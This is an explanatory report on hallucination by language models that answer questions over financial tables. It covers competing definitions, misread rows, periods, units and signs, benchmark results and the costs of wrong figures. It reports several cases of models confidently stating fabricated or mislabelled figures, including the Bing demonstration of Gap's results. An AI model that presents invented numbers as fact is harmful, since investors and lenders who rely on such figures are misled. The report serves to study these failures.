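# Hallucination in language models that answer questions over financial tables, and what reliability is acceptable

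## What counts as a hallucination when a model reads a financial table?

A language model hallucinates when it makes a statement that its source or the facts do not support, such as an invented court case or biography. In finance, the term mostly concerns numbers, as when a model is asked for a company's profit and gives the wrong figure in a fluent sentence. Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations, and the definition they choose affects the rates they publish.

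### How a table reaches a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure does not look up figures as a database would. Including the table in the input makes the right digits far more probable, but the model can still produce a number when the table is missing.

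A model receives a table as text or as an image. For text, software flattens the grid into lines of characters, with marks between the cells. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test built on US company filings, converted every filing into Markdown, a plain-text format that keeps headings and tables. The model must then work out from the order of the characters which column a number belongs to. An image, such as a scanned account statement, keeps the layout, but the model must first recognise the digits. *HalluScope* (2026), a study of models that accept images, classes misread text and numbers as hallucinations of perception, and arithmetic mistakes separately as errors of reasoning.

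Long documents need a further step, retrieval, which selects the passages a model receives before it answers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) describes a simple version, used on annual reports that can run to 700 pages or more. Software cuts each report into chunks of 1,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by 200. It converts the question and every chunk into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model only the five chunks closest to the question. If the heading of a table falls in one chunk and its lower rows in another, the model may receive rows of figures with no years above them.

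Much of the research uses filings that US public companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These include the 10-K, an annual report with audited financial statements, and the 10-Q, a report with unaudited statements for each of the first three quarters. The figures in the statements also carry machine-readable XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) tags. For example, the tagged data for a printed "1,250" may record that the item is revenue, the value is 1,250,000,000, the unit is the US dollar and the period is the year 2025. A person or model that sees only the printed table has to work out the same facts from the row label, the column heading and a note reading "in millions".

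### One table and seven wrong answers

The following table belongs to an invented company. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,250 | 1,100 |
| Operating income | 175 | 150 |
| EBITDA | 210 | 180 |
| Total debt | 700 | 640 |
| Result on disposals | (12) | 5 |

EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of long-lived assets over the years they are used. Operating income is calculated after those charges, so it is 35 million lower than EBITDA in 2025. The result on disposals is the profit or loss from selling assets such as buildings or subsidiaries. Accountants put negative numbers in brackets, so the 2025 figure is a loss of 12 million, after a gain of 5 million the year before.

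Suppose someone asks for a company's EBITDA in 2025, and the right answer is 210 million dollars. A model that answers "210 dollars" has made a scale error. It found the right digits but missed the note above the table that gives the units, so its answer is a million times too small. An answer of 180 million is the previous year's EBITDA, taken from the wrong column, and an answer of 175 million is operating income for 2025, taken from the wrong row. These three answers are misread figures. Their digits all appear in the table, so a hurried reader who looks for them there may not catch the error. An answer of 223 million is a fabricated figure, because 223 appears nowhere in the table and no sensible calculation leads to it.

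A model can also get the sign of a number wrong. If it ignores the brackets that mark a loss, it may write "The company made a gain of 12 million on disposals" when the company lost 12 million.

Calculated figures are harder to classify. Revenue rose from 1,100 million to 1,250 million, so growth was 150 / 1,100, or 13.6%. A model that divides by the later year's revenue instead gets 150 / 1,250, or 12.0%. That answer uses the wrong base and doesn't appear in the table, but the division is correct and the inputs can be traced to the table.

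Finally, suppose someone asks how much interest the company paid in 2025. The table gives the debt but not the interest, so the assistant should abstain and say that the table does not contain the answer. A reply of "42 million" would imply a believable interest rate of 6% on the year-end debt, but nothing in the table supports it. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this failure "false acceptance" in *K-FinHallu*, a Korean test of conversations about financial documents, and count it as a hallucination. They also count refusals to answer when the documents contain the answer. This is broader than the ordinary definition, which requires the model to have stated something.

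### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or misrepresents the document given to the model. For example, the model might have the table and still wrongly report 2025 EBITDA as 180 million. An extrinsic hallucination is an answer from the model's memory that does not match the facts.

Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, give an early example of extrinsic hallucination. They asked several models 560 questions about the prices of 70 stocks on dates in 2022, which the training data of Meta's Llama 2 covered. The models had no document to consult, so the test illustrates reliance on memory, though the models are long out of date. The smallest version of Llama 2 got no price exactly right, and its answers were off by more than $6,000 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4 declined to answer any of the questions.

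Papers define extrinsic hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares an extrinsic answer with the model's training data instead of with the facts. Suppose a model's training ended before the invented company published its 2025 results. Asked for the latest annual revenue without being given a document, it answers 1,100 million. This is an extrinsic hallucination if the answer is checked against the facts, but *HalluLens* would class it as a factuality error rather than a hallucination, because it agrees with everything the model had access to. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published definitions, also records an older sense, in which an extrinsic hallucination is any output that the source can neither support nor contradict. The 42 million of interest fits that definition even though the model was given a document.

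Intrinsic hallucination matters more for questions about tables. Financial figures go out of date quickly and many are private, so a model shouldn't rely on its memory for them, even when its memory is correct.

### The dispute over misread figures

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts any wrong figure as a hallucination. Its benchmark takes sentences from the 10-K reports of large US companies, hides a number in each and asks a model to restore it from the tables and the neighbouring text. A number is kept only if three leading models agree that the context is sufficient to recover it. Because the answer can always be recovered from the context, the paper treats any failure to match it as an intrinsic hallucination, so the hallucination rate is the same as the error rate. The case for this usage is that 180 million misrepresents the table just as 223 million does, and either would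 mislead an investor who relied on it.

Spörer uses a different definition, under which a hallucination is a claim that the source does not support. His benchmark, Financial Touchstone, consists of six standard questions about each of 495 annual reports from many countries, and a second language model grades the answers. The grader is instructed to treat a number that appears in the text but is attached to the wrong label or year as an error, not a hallucination. Spörer argues that this distinction makes grading more consistent. It also allows hallucination and accuracy to be measured separately. On questions for which retrieval had worked, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 0.08% but an accuracy of only 76.6%.

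The seven wrong answers come out as follows under the two sets of rules.

| Wrong answer | Fault | Zhang and colleagues | Spörer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA of 210 dollars | Scale | Hallucination | Error |
| EBITDA of 180 million | Period | Hallucination | Error |
| EBITDA of 175 million | Row | Hallucination | Error |
| Gain of 12 million | Sign | Hallucination | Error |
| Growth of 12.0% | Base | Hallucination | Unclear |
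| EBITDA of 223 million | Fabricated | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Interest of 42 million | Not in the table | Excluded from the test | Hallucination |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a single figure, and gets only these seven wrong. Counting every wrong figure as a hallucination gives a rate of 7%. Zhang and colleagues would have removed the question about interest beforehand, which leaves six wrong answers out of 99, or 6.1%. Under Spörer's rules the rate is 2%, or 3% if the growth figure counts. A supplier could therefore advertise a rate of 2% and a critic could cite 7% for the same answers.

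It is unclear whether the growth figure counts as a hallucination, because the rule about misread tables covers numbers that appear in the text, and 12.0% does not. Several models gave plausible growth rates for Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender, that the retrieved passages did not support, and Spörer recorded these as hallucinations. The grader must judge whether a rate calculated from genuine inputs but with the wrong base belongs in the same category.

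Grading tolerances make the count of hallucinations even less clear. Spörer's grader allows for "unit differences", presumably so that 1.25 billion can match 1,250 million, but a lenient grader might accept "210 dollars" under the same wording. Zhang and colleagues round both numbers to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. An answer of "0.2 billion" would therefore pass as the 2025 EBITDA, although it would also match the 2024 EBITDA of 180 million and the operating income of 175 million.

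Definitions in other work on finance differ in similar ways. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a misstated figure and a wrong reporting period as examples of unfaithful answers, and *FRED* (2025) adds "temporal" and "numerical" to an existing list of hallucination types because such errors are frequent in finance. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, defines hallucination even more broadly, as information that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual", according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). All seven wrong answers meet that definition if the model states them without qualification.

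*FinChain* (2025), a test of financial reasoning, defines hallucination more narrowly, as content that the input does not support, and lists wrong signs and mismatched units separately. Jiang and colleagues also list wrong units, periods, formulas and metrics separately. But their categories can overlap, because their definition of a numeric hallucination includes fabricated numbers that contradict the evidence, and a wrong period contradicts it too. One model in their tests recalled 70% and 65% correctly but swapped the years. They describe that answer both as a mistake about time and as a hallucinated comparison.

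The mix of errors in a benchmark is poor evidence of which kind of wrong figure is more common in practice. Chen and colleagues report that 81.3% of the hallucinations in PHANTOM, a collection of true and false answers about US filings, are misrepresentations of the source. A language model wrote those false answers on request, so the share reflects how the collection was built and may not match the errors assistants make in use.

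Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination when the model expresses uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the term for wrong answers given without expressed uncertainty, since a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. Under this definition, "EBITDA may have been 180 million, but the column headings are unclear" would not be a hallucination even if the figure were wrong. They examined papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

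Kim and colleagues then sort the confident errors by rephrasing the same question about ten times. They call an error a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. They devised the test for knowledge stored in the model, but it can also be applied to tables, where either category can include misread or fabricated figures. For example, a fabricated 223 million would be a semantic illusion if rephrasing the question produced the correct 210 million, while a misread 180 million that came back every time would be a confabulation, even though that figure appears in the table.

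Distinguishing misread figures from fabricated ones helps whoever has to fix the system, because a misread figure points to a problem with rows, columns or units, while a fabricated one suggests that the model never received the data it needed. The distinction matters much less to someone relying on the answer, since 180 million and 223 million are both wrong and believable. The following sections therefore cover both kinds of error, regardless of which ones researchers call hallucinations.

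## How does a model misread a table?

Suppose someone asks about the invented company from the previous section: "How did the result on disposals change in 2025?" The company made a gain of 5 million dollars in 2024 and a loss of 12 million in 2025, so the right answer is a fall of 17 million. To answer, a system must find the right table, turn it into text, match each number to its row and column, apply the unit and the sign, and subtract. An error at any step can produce a wrong answer that is fluent and believable.

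### Finding the right table

Companies may report the same item, such as the result on disposals, in every annual and quarterly report and again in tables for single divisions. These tables often differ only in a date or the name of a division. Because retrieval selects tables by similarity in meaning, it can easily return the wrong one.

*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) measured this problem on a diagnostic set of questions about tables. The retrieval model Qwen3-E4B ranked a table from the right group first for 76% to 86% of the questions, depending on the format of the tables, but ranked the exact table first for only 19% to 26%. Rephrasing the questions made little difference. If the invented company's 2024 report ranked first, the model answering the question would compare 2024 with 2023 and miss the loss.

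Standard wording causes similar problems in prose. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the main risks facing Zeekr, an electric car maker. One system ranked general passages about Chinese listing rules above passages about Zeekr's own sales. Errors also occur when a model receives the whole filing and no ranking is needed. In the same paper, a model given the full 10-K for each question answered 64 of 143 questions fully correctly.

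### From a grid to lines of text

If a table is in a PDF, parsing software usually converts the page into text before the model reads it. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test how well specialised parsers and general models do this. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells a parser. On 1,753 pages of tables, including 319 from a collection of financial tables, the best LlamaIndex product scored 94.6 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1. These scores are not the percentage of figures that are correct, because each page's score is the lower of two numbers, one for how much content the parser recovered and one that drops with each serious error, such as swapped column headings. On one page of text, a parser from Mistral added a table of percentages that the document did not contain, so a model that quoted the table accurately would still give a fabricated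 figure.

Even a perfect conversion to text loses the table's grid layout. In Markdown, the row in the example becomes "Result on disposals | (12) | 5", while the years are on a separate line at the top. The model therefore has to match (12) to 2025 by position, which is easy with two columns and much harder with forty.

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues isolated the effect of this flattening, called serialisation, in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026). They generated tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. They wrote out each table twice, once row by row with the headings listed at the start, and once column by column with each heading beside its values. Each question gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row. On the tallest tables, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage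 points higher with row-by-row text, depending on the model. On the widest tables, it was 35 to 59 points higher with column-by-column text.

The wrong answers followed the same pattern. When the widest tables were in row-by-row text, the model Qwen Coder 3B picked a cell from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4%. Row-by-row text keeps the values of a row together, but the model must match each value to a heading by its position among 64 columns. This explanation fits the results, but Ma and colleagues did not examine what happens inside the models. They used three small models and artificial tables. Most financial statements have many rows and only two or three columns of figures, which suits row-by-row text. Tables with a column for every quarter or division are riskier.

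Format matters less in tests closer to ordinary use. In *TableEval* (2025), three models scored about 2 points higher with tables in HTML or LaTeX than with tables in Markdown. HTML and LaTeX can mark a cell that spans several columns. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents (systems that search and use tools over several steps) answered more questions correctly with HTML than with a form of Markdown, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats and found that their ranking depended on the dataset.

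The best format can also depend on the question. JSON repeats the column name beside every value. According to *TABQAWORLD* (2026), this helps a model look up a single cell but hurts calculations across several rows. Images of tables can be harder for models to read than text. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 77.2% of questions correctly from images and 85.6% from HTML.

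### Headings, periods and segments

Financial tables often have layered headings. A quarterly report may print "Three months ended September 30" above two columns marked 2025 and 2024, and "Nine months ended September 30" above two more marked the same way. Each upper heading sits in a merged cell that spans two columns. Standard Markdown has no merged cells, so converting the table may attach the upper heading to only one of its columns, or leave two columns labelled just "2025". *TableEval* found that models were about twice as good at detecting merged cells in HTML as in Markdown.

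Rows can be nested too. *Cost-Effective Numerical QA over Semi-Structured Table* (2026) gives the example of "Consulting Revenue" under "Managed Services". Indentation may be the only sign that the first label belongs to the second, and a parser can easily drop the indentation.

Spreadsheets provide some evidence of how much clear structure helps. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial assistants on questions about Excel files. The assistants scored 78% to 86% on cell ranges that the file formally defined as tables, but 48% to 58% on ranges that merely looked like tables, where they had to infer the rows and columns. The questions about the two kinds of range were different, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

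Even with clear headings, the model must choose the right period. A question about "the third quarter" could lead it to the three-month or the nine-month column. Chi and colleagues instruct their system to use the three-month figure unless the question states otherwise. In *FinanceComplexQA*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that systems compared incompatible periods even after retrieving the relevant evidence.

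Cheng and colleagues also saw systems give a figure for the whole company when the question was about a segment, a part of the business that the company reports on separately. A system can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the invented company's retail segment lost 9 million on disposals, the row in the segment table would have the same label as the row for the whole company, so a system could take the real segment figure and give it as the loss for the whole company.

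### Units and signs

A note such as "in millions, except per-share amounts" usually appears once, above the table, and the model must apply it to some numbers but not others. If retrieval separates the note from the rows, the model may never receive it. A model that does receive the note can still ignore it. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a model that extracted the right revenue figure but ignored "in millions", then applied the unit correctly on its second attempt.

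Models also make errors when they convert between units. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) reports that models with roughly 35 billion parameters found the right values but misplaced the decimal point when they converted yuan into units of 10,000 yuan. One answer was -1936.82 instead of -19368.16. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), Mistral Small 4 got about 70% of unit-conversion questions right, and some of its wrong answers were off by a power of ten.

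Parsing can drop the round brackets that mark a number as negative. Doulcet and colleagues rate missing round brackets in ordinary text as a minor error, but in accounts the same error turns a loss into a gain. The invented company's result on disposals would then seem to have risen by 7 million instead of falling by 17 million.

A model can also read the brackets correctly but lose the minus sign when it writes the answer. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) tested subtractions with negative results and found that models often produced the right digits without the minus sign. Yet the models' internal activity consistently distinguished negative results from positive ones, so the sign was represented internally but did not reach the output. *FinVeriQA* (2026) found a similar fault in financial calculations, where every time the small model Ministral 3 8B got a change wrong, it had dropped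 the minus sign, for example by writing 11.30 instead of -11.30. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports that even current frontier systems make sign errors in otherwise correct mathematics.

An answer can be correct without a minus sign, as in "fell by 17 million". The grading instructions of *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial data, allow this when the context makes the direction clear.

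### Calculating the answer

When a model calculates without a tool, it predicts the digits of the result as it would any other text. In *FinVeriQA*, Mistral-7B gave a number for every problem but was right only 29% of the time. In one case, it answered with a rise of 6.83% when the correct answer was a fall of 9.44%. A calculator or a short program prevents such arithmetic errors, but the model still has to supply the right inputs and formula. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) examined 80 failures by DeepSeek-R1, which wrote programs to do its calculations. Wrong formulas accounted for 1 of the 20 failures on easy questions and 14 of the 40 on hard ones.

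Shaik and colleagues give an example in which an assistant used the wrong denominator. They asked for operating cash flow per dollar of deferred preneed revenue, which is income the company has not yet recognised from services that customers have arranged in advance. The assistant divided 945 million dollars by 16 billion, the figure for preneed revenue, instead of by 1.76 billion, the deferred part, and got about 6 cents instead of 54.

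Systems can also confuse a change in percentage points with a percent change, as Cheng and colleagues found. For example, the invented company's operating income rose from 13.6% of revenue in 2024 to 14.0% in 2025. That share rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about 3%.

### What FAITH measured

In FAITH, models must restore masked numbers in sentences from 10-K reports. Zhang and colleagues took the sentences from the section in which management discusses the results, using reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, filed in 2024. The model received the masked sentence, the sentences just before and after it, the section's tables, and the sentences that introduced those tables. An answer counted as correct only if both the value and its unit were right.

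Each masked number had to meet three conditions. First, only one answer could fit, so the prompt specified which kind of value to give, since an increase can be expressed as 10% or as 5 million dollars. Second, the sentence had to be consistent with the tables, and Zhang and colleagues relied on the care that companies take with their 10-Ks to ensure this. Third, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had to agree that the question was answerable.

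In a pilot study, financial experts checked how well agreement among the three models worked. The experts judged 300 of 1,124 numbers to be answerable. All three models accepted 287 numbers, and the experts agreed about 276 of them. No expert labelled the main set, which contains 2,406 numbers from 453 companies.

Zhang and colleagues divided the questions into four types of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of three of the 16 models on the main set.

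| Type | What the model must do | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | Copy one cell | 1,606 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 34.7% |
| Comparative | Compare one item across periods or categories | 635 | 94.0% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
| Bivariate | Combine two items, as in a profit margin | 135 | 96.3% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Multivariate | Combine three or more items, or take several steps | 10 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

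Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest overall accuracy, at 95.6%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 91.9% and GPT-4.1 at 89.2%. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest, at 15.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning becomes more complex. The pilot results mostly support this. GPT-4.1, for example, dropped from 93.9% on lookups to 72.7% on bivariate calculations. The main set gives weaker support, since both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B did better on bivariate calculations than on lookups.

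Zhang and colleagues assigned types in the main set by taking the one most often named by the models that had answered correctly, which also affects the comparison. The four types add up to 2,386 items, 20 fewer than the full set, presumably because no model solved those 20. If so, the hardest questions do not lower any type's score.

Scale errors were a particular problem for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Correcting them would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe the 37.0% as accuracy on values alone, but their results table lists it as overall accuracy and gives 40.9% for values. By either figure, about three in ten of the model's wrong answers had the right digits at the wrong magnitude. Llama's accuracy on units such as dollar and percent signs also fell from 95.3% in the pilot to 42.5% in the main set. The drop suggests that the model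 often left units out, which is a different fault from misreading the note above a table.

The hardest example in the paper requires a model to infer an amount that the table does not contain. A property fund bought a 90% interest in a venture that bought the Mohawk Commons shopping centre for $62.1 million. The masked number was the price of the fund's interest, $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, which leaves out the loan that paid for most of the purchase.

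Only Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer. The table listed 7.2 million dollars of debt for Mohawk Commons, which was the reporting company's share, and an ownership stake of 18.1%. Gemini divided the debt by the stake to estimate the whole loan at 39.7 million. Subtracting this from the purchase price left 22.4 million of equity, and 90% of that is 20.2 million. The 55.9 million came from using the wrong method, not from misreading a cell or multiplying incorrectly.

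Zhang and colleagues' main set has only ten multivariate items, so the gap between Gemini's 90% and Claude's 80% is a single question. Nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 98%. Three of the tested models also selected the questions, which probably favours them, because the selection removed any question that at least one of them considered unanswerable. In the pilot, this rule would have removed 24 of the 300 questions that experts considered answerable and kept 11 that they considered unanswerable, or 3.8% of those accepted. A similar share of unanswerable questions in the main set could explain some of the best models' errors. All 16 tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

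### Which failures recur in newer tests

Three studies from 2026 describe how more recent systems fail. Cheng and colleagues used 2,026 questions about 1,009 financial documents in Chinese and English, with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They name five types of failure:

- Numeric drift is a correct formula with the wrong period, denominator, unit or sign.
- Evidence omission is ignoring a table or chart that the answer needs.
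- Layout confusion is separating a value from its heading, caption or footnote.
- Over-synthesis is adding plausible claims about an industry that the documents do not support.
- Weak planning is giving generic steps when the question calls for a plan based on the documents.

Shaik and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on documents from 12 industries, including finance. They found four common failures: losing or mixing up values from several documents, inventing values, ignoring the requested method, and calculating incorrectly. In one case, a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million when the 10-K reported $2,977 million. In another, it added annual growth of 4% to a forecast although the prompt specified a formula without it.

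Chi and colleagues sorted wrong answers about company filings into ten types. Models invented information, contradicted the evidence, inferred too much from it or failed to combine it. They made errors in numerical precision, units, periods and calculation. They also misunderstood questions and used long contexts poorly. The table compares the main failures in the three studies.

| Failure | Cheng and colleagues | Chi and colleagues | Shaik and colleagues |
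|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence missed or badly combined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented or unsupported content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong item or entity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong calculation or denominator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong period | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Wrong unit or scale | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Lost minus sign | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The first four failures recur in all three studies, even though the systems and documents differ. The gaps in the lower rows are weaker evidence, because a study may have counted a wrong period or a lost sign under a broader heading. Chi and colleagues' categories for numerical errors and misunderstood questions closely match those of Jiang and colleagues, so the two lists are not independent evidence.

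Only Chi and colleagues report what share of errors each type of failure accounts for. Invention was the most common type in every system they compared. On 100 questions from a test called SECQUE, their own system made about 26 errors, against 68 to 82 for the others. Errors of numerical precision, such as bad rounding, made up 15% of their system's errors, or about four answers, and none of the other systems' errors. Chi and colleagues infer that precision becomes the main obstacle once retrieval improves. Four answers are limited evidence, but the inference is plausible because a system has to retrieve the right table before it can make a rounding error on the right number.

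## Why is a wrong figure so costly in finance?

The harm from a wrong figure depends on how people use it. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a bank branch may waste a customer's afternoon, but people can use a wrong EBITDA in a valuation, a loan test and a trade before anyone checks the table again.

### A loan that turns on one cell

Companies often borrow under covenants, which are conditions they must meet until they repay the loan. Suppose the invented company's loan requires total debt to stay below 3.5 times EBITDA. In 2025 its debt was 700 million dollars and its EBITDA was 210 million, so the ratio is 3.33 and the company complies. A model that takes EBITDA from the 2024 column gets 700/180, or 3.89, and wrongly reports a breach. A breach usually allows the lender to renegotiate the terms or demand early repayment, so a false report of one could start an expensive dispute.

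With 700 million of debt, the debt-to-EBITDA ratio reaches 3.5 when EBITDA falls to 200 million. An error of less than 5% is therefore enough to change the result, but some much larger errors do no harm.

| EBITDA in the answer | Fault | Debt / EBITDA | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | None | 3.33 | Complies |
| 180 million | Wrong year | 3.89 | False breach |
| 175 million | Wrong row | 4.00 | False breach |
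| 240 million | 30 million too high | 2.92 | Complies |
| 223 million | Fabricated | 3.14 | Complies |
| 210 dollars | Scale | 3.3 million | Absurd |

The answers of 180 million and 240 million are both wrong by 30 million, but only the first changes the decision, and it would be harmless if the covenant allowed a ratio of 4.0. The fabricated figure also does not change the result, and the scale error is so large that a reader would probably notice it.

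A wrong figure can also hide a real breach. If the same covenant had applied in 2024, the company would have failed it, because 640/180 is 3.56. A model that took EBITDA from the 2025 column would get 640/210, or 3.05, and pass the company. This may be the worse mistake for the lender, because the company has little reason to point it out, whereas a company wrongly accused of a breach will check the table and object.

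### How a small error grows

Many financial figures are used to calculate other figures. Suppose an investor values the invented company at 8 times EBITDA and subtracts the debt to value the shares, ignoring any cash. The correct EBITDA gives 8 × 210 − 700, or 980 million dollars. Using the previous year's by mistake gives 8 × 180 − 700, or 740 million. EBITDA is 14% too low, but the value of the shares is 24% too low, because the same debt is subtracted from a lower estimate of the business's value. An owner who sold at that price would give up 240 million.

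Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how much summarizing a financial report can change a later decision. They had GPT-5.4 mini reduce management's discussion of results in 300 quarterly reports to short lists of bullet points. Two other models then classified each company's outlook as bullish, neutral or bearish. Their classification changed for 31.5% of the reports when they were given the summary instead of the full text, compared with 7.0% when they were given the full text a second time.

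The main problem with the summaries was missing context, not wrong figures. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back, 37% of the changed judgements returned to the original one, compared with 16% to 19% when they added other facts. Models made all the judgements, so the experiment does not measure what investors would have done. Still, it suggests that checking every number in a summary is not enough to keep a judgement from changing.

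Borrowed money magnifies the loss from a wrong figure. A fund that invests 20 million dollars of its own and 80 million of borrowed money loses half of its own money if its holdings fall by 10%. Even without borrowing, a small percentage error on a large position can cost more than an analyst's annual salary.

Many financial actions are also hard to undo. An investor who sells shares because of a misread figure can usually buy them back only at the new price. When a company corrects a published figure, the trades investors made in the meantime still stand. A wrong figure in a draft does far less harm, because someone can correct it before anyone acts on it.

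### Why a reader may not notice

Wang (2026) argues in *Confidently Wrong* that confident errors get past automated filters as well as readers. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a misread balance-sheet line could cost an institutional investor millions of dollars. The loan example shows why the problem is worse for numbers. Ratios of 3.33 and 3.89 are both ordinary for a company with debt, so neither looks wrong without the table.

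Greater accuracy can make reviewers less careful. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about "automation complacency", in which staff miss errors because the model is usually right. A reviewer who finds a mistake in one of every 500 answers, rather than one in ten, may stop checking answers against the source.

Junior staff may also trust AI output more than their reviewers do. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports the results of a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, of its own users. Among analysts and associates, 43% said that AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. The survey does not show which group was right, but junior staff often prepare the work, so an error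 they trust may reach a reviewer unflagged.

### One error, many customers

Suppose 1,000 customers each ask a different adviser for a company's EBITDA, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. About ten customers will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one assistant instead, it may have the same 1% chance of misreading the table, but it gives everyone the same answer. The average is still ten wrong answers, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. If they all act on the wrong figure, they may sell at once and push down the price they receive.

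*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) provides some evidence that systems built on the same model behave alike. Its trading agents received an announcement and could buy, sell or hold. Across four batches of runs, among the agents that traded on the announcement, those based on Mistral all bought, those based on Qwen all sold, and those based on Llama were split in proportions that varied between batches. All four batches used the same announcement, so the pattern might not hold for other news or even other wording. The agents were reacting to news rather than reading tables, but systems that share a model could also misread a table in the same way.

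When many customers receive the same wrong answer, the firm can correct the error in one place, but it still has to find every customer who has already acted on the answer.

### Three documented cases

In February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot by asking it to summarise the clothing company Gap's third-quarter results for 2022. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked the answer in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), a post that the AI Incident Database has reproduced. The table compares Bing's figures with those in Gap's announcement, Gap Inc. (2022). The adjusted figures leave out certain one-off items.

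| Item | Bing's answer | Gap, as reported | Gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 37.4%, described as adjusted | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Operating margin | 5.9%, described as adjusted | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $0.42, described as adjusted | $0.77 | $0.71 |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 3.7 points | 4.8 points | 3.7 points |

The gross margin is a real figure with the wrong label. Brereton calls the operating margin "completely made up" because 5.9% does not appear in the document, but a faulty calculation could also explain it. Gap's operating income was 186 million dollars, after a charge of 53 million and a gain of 83 million from selling a distribution centre. Adding back the charge without removing the gain gives 239 million, which is 5.9% of net sales of 4.04 billion, though the match may be a coincidence. The earnings per share of $0.42 have no obvious explanation.

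Bing also generated a claim that Gap expected annual sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage, but Gap had warned that fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage. The demonstration then compared Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company, and gave Lululemon's earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. Lululemon's earnings per share were 3.9 times Gap's according to Bing's figures, but the true ratio was 2.6 or 2.8, depending on which Gap figure is used.

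Bing's wrong figures went unnoticed for days, although a single mistake in a Google demonstration had cut Google's market value by billions of dollars, according to Gordon (2023). The case shows that a large audience can miss wrong figures in fluent answers. It does not show that an investor lost money, and a product from early 2023 is a poor guide to current systems.

The second case did not involve a language model. JPMorgan Chase lost about 6 billion dollars in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. In its review, the bank blamed the loss partly on a spreadsheet that calculated Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose under all but the worst conditions (Treasury & Risk, 2013). Banks often set limits on this figure, so an estimate that is too low can make a dangerous position look acceptable.

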